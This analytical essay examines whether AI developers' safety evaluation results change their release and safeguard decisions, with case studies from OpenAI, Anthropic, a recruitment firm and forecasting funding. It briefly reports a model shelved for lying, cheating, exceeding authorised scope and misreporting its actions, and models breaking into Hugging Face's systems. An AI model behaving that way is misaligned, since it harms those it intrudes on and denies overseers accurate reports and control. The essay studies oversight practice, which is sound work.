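Within about three months of the Opus 4 release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also announced that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that they had added safeguards. OpenAI's case is the best documented. In April 2025 it reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would put them at the "High" level in its policy. The policy required safeguards at that level, and OpenAI later added them. This sequence suggests that test results influenced the decision to add safeguards.

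Google DeepMind and xAI are harder to judge because they published less about their safeguards. Four companies acted within three months, possibly because their models had reached similar abilities at about the same time, or because the others found it awkward not to act once Anthropic had.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the release.

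Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether it stayed within the scope people had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

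The evidence that test results changed the decision is stronger here than for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI had planned a commercial launch on a set date, but the test results were bad and it abandoned the launch, citing them. The company was also already prepared to act on such tests. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

However, comparing a model with the previous one is different from holding it to a standard fixed in advance. A company that stops a release only when the model is worse than the last one could release a long series of equally deceptive models.

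Other circumstances probably made the decision easier. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. A year earlier, the same test results might not have stopped a launch.

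An incident caused that two-week pause, so it shouldn't count as evidence that testing works. A separate decision in August does count, because it followed from test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra after internal evaluations, so it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Its published policy already required safeguards during development at the "Critical" level, so OpenAI had written down the response before it had the result.

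A result can change a decision without improving it. We can't calculate the realised value of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because nobody will observe how much harm the model would have done had it been released. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks the decision was right but that a private company shouldn't be the one making it. A company bears only part of the harm its models cause, so the next company to get similar results might reasonably expect to profit from releasing its model.

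### Anthropic's judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's higher biological and chemical threshold, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

The evidence included an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also found that the model made pervasive errors of judgment, such as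 overestimating how novel its ideas were.

The feasibility scores suggest that the model is well short of replacing an expert, but the estimated time saved nearly doubled. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold, but asks what higher number would have led to a different conclusion. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

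The safeguards followed the same pattern as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

Anthropic also had reasons for safeguards that didn't depend on CB-2. In June, it judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold but still thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The public evidence therefore shows only that the November result accompanied the decision, though the result may have played a larger part. If Anthropic had privately planned to restrict access further after a feasibility score of 6, for example, the exercise was a real check that confirmed the plan. Publishing that cutoff beforehand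 would have let outsiders tell whether the result could have changed the decision.

Anthropic also updated its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. There may be good reasons for the change, but an auditor comparing the June and November judgments would need to know whether each model would have passed under both versions.

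Evidence has also led Anthropic to loosen safeguards. In August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Researchers complain when a model refuses a legitimate question, but a successful attacker doesn't report that the filter failed, so companies that respond mainly to the feedback they receive may loosen safeguards more readily than they tighten them.

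### What company reports leave out

Mowshowitz's question about the triggering score came up earlier in STREAM, a 2025 checklist by McCaslin and others for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, developers should report what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they wrote this down before testing. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the checklist with spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

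Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included the one about what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, and OpenAI's policy provided for "indicative thresholds", but readers couldn't tell from the reports which combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

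Reed and colleagues show how other omissions can hide information a decision-maker needs. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who relied on the easier version would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

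In 2025, a critic who runs a website on AI companies' safety claims complained more broadly that the companies mostly didn't explain why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the company's four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded, without explaining why, that the model fell short of the danger threshold. Google DeepMind didn't state what results would have changed its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic didn't explain how it had determined that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The critic also doubted that test results had much effect on companies' decisions.

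There is strong evidence that companies explain their test results badly, but weaker evidence that the results have little effect, because a company can act on results without explaining them well. The results in one of the criticised reports are probably why Claude Sonnet 4 didn't get the stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are clearer counterexamples. Reed and colleagues also examined only three reports, left out uplift trials and red-teaming, and thought that reporting was becoming more detailed.

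Companies may want room for judgment when several imperfect tests disagree. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk, and that it could revise this set later. Doing this would complete most of step 3 in public.

### Findings every fortnight and three changes in five months

Outsiders rarely see what a firm does between one test and the next, but Zhang and Esposito studied this at micro1, a recruitment firm whose AI agent, Zara, interviews job applicants by video. They looked at ordinary reliability problems, such as frozen video and awkward interruptions, but the firm's difficulties in using its test results could easily arise in safety testing too.

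From late March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. The firm made only three changes to the live agent's behaviour in that time, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. Its log of code changes contains no reference to any finding from the reviews.

Critical failures occurred in 2.8% of interviews in late March, peaked at 6.3% in early May and fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito interpret the spring figures as showing a problem that had been found but not yet fixed, and suggest that the firm lacked fixes more than information. But the rate began falling about two months before the next logged update, so something other than that update must explain at least part of the improvement. The firm may have changed settings that its log didn't cover, its supplier may have updated the underlying AI model, or the mix of applicants may have changed.

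The researchers also checked whether engineers tended to change the code soon after getting results. Of the groups of changes, 63% came within a week of reviewers signing off on scores, compared with the 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence either way, because the method detected the connection only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change followed a finding within three weeks.

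Testing before release may have been more useful. Reviewers' average rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 on one experimental version. Engineers reversed one of the changes they had been testing, and the fault never reached job applicants. Nobody recorded whether the engineers acted because of the reviews or because of their own tests, though one line in the log would have been enough.

The record also needs to include who did the scoring. A stricter reviewer joined in May, and the average score stayed flat from then on. After adjusting for the reviewers' different standards, Zhang and Esposito found clear improvement. A manager who relied on the unadjusted average could have reversed changes that were working.

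Test results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether its agent had changed as much as it did around the largest update. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks, but it is a good reason to record the date of each result.

The programme covered every interview, so the researchers had no comparison group and couldn't measure its effect. They calculated how large the effect would have to be to cover the programme's cost. Reviewers' pay totalled $7,806 a month, and by September applicants were filing 428 fewer interview-related support tickets a month than expected from earlier trends. If each ticket costs the firm $100, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it would have to have caused at least 73%. Engineers may be able to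 say whether 18% is plausible, though they can't prove either share.

Zhang and Esposito recommend recording which finding prompted each change, and varying the intensity of testing over time according to a plan, to measure the effect properly. An AI developer could do both for its safety tests, but should vary only the tests whose results it can safely do without.

### The dispute over funding for forecasting

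Forecasting has received far more money than that programme, and its effects are even harder to trace. In 2026 a forecaster who had ranked first on the platform Manifold for about a year argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, should stop funding forecasting. By the forecaster's count, the movement has spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute.

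The critic compares forecasting with other causes the same donors have funded. Charities can point to lives saved from malaria and hens no longer kept in cages, but according to the critic it is hard to find an important decision that a forecast demonstrably improved. The critic adds that most of the forecasting money has gone to platforms and tools, and would expect more spending on answers to important questions if the method were useful.

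The institute's chief executive agrees that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute still finds it hard to tailor forecasts about policies to decision-makers' needs. But the chief executive says that the institute's work has informed US national security officials, government agencies and AI companies' policies on dangerous capabilities, and that most of the details are confidential.

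The best public example involves Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Forecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks wasn't central to disagreements about AI's effects. According to the chief executive, these results partly inspired the funder to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and its public announcement cites the tournament.

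This example has a named decision-maker, a finding and an action that fits it, but it doesn't show what the funder would have done without the tournament. Many people could see in the early 2020s that existing benchmarks were becoming too easy for AI, and the funder might have invited the same proposals anyway. The institute's other public evidence is mostly citations, including in the *International AI Safety Report* and the *New York Times*. These show that people read the forecasts, but people can also cite a forecast to support a decision they have already made.

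The lack of documented cases is some evidence for the critic, though secrecy weakens it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that forecasting has improved several major decisions. Suppose also that the chance of finding no well-documented public case is 50% if it has, because of confidentiality, and 95% if it hasn't. Finding none should then lower your estimate to about 34%. A private assurance from the organisation that received the money shouldn't raise it by much.

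The chief executive believes think tanks and research groups such as Our World in Data are a fairer comparison than malaria charities, because their benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The comparison seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that any of these organizations is worth its cost.

Spending $100 million on forecasting would break even if it made $10 billion of spending on AI policy just 1% more effective. The critic distrusts arguments of this kind because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Forecasts could also have made decisions worse. A company that relied on forecasts that underestimated AI progress might have started preparing safeguards too late. Neither side has shown whether forecasts made decisions better or worse.

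The institute could have its impact audited without breaking confidentiality. It already shows its case studies to its funders and asks them to assess the impact, but funders have their own reasons to believe they spent the money well. Someone who neither funds nor works for the institute could compare the clients' original plans with what the clients did, and publish only the totals.

A funder could also run an experiment by commissioning forecasts for 200 grant applications and asking its staff for a provisional decision on each. Staff would then see the forecasts for a randomly chosen half before making final decisions on all 200. Staff would probably change some decisions on a second look even without forecasts, so the funder would compare how many decisions changed in each half. If staff changed 5% of decisions without forecasts and 15% with them, the forecasts changed about one decision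 in ten. The funder could later check whether the grants approved with forecasts turned out better than those approved without them.
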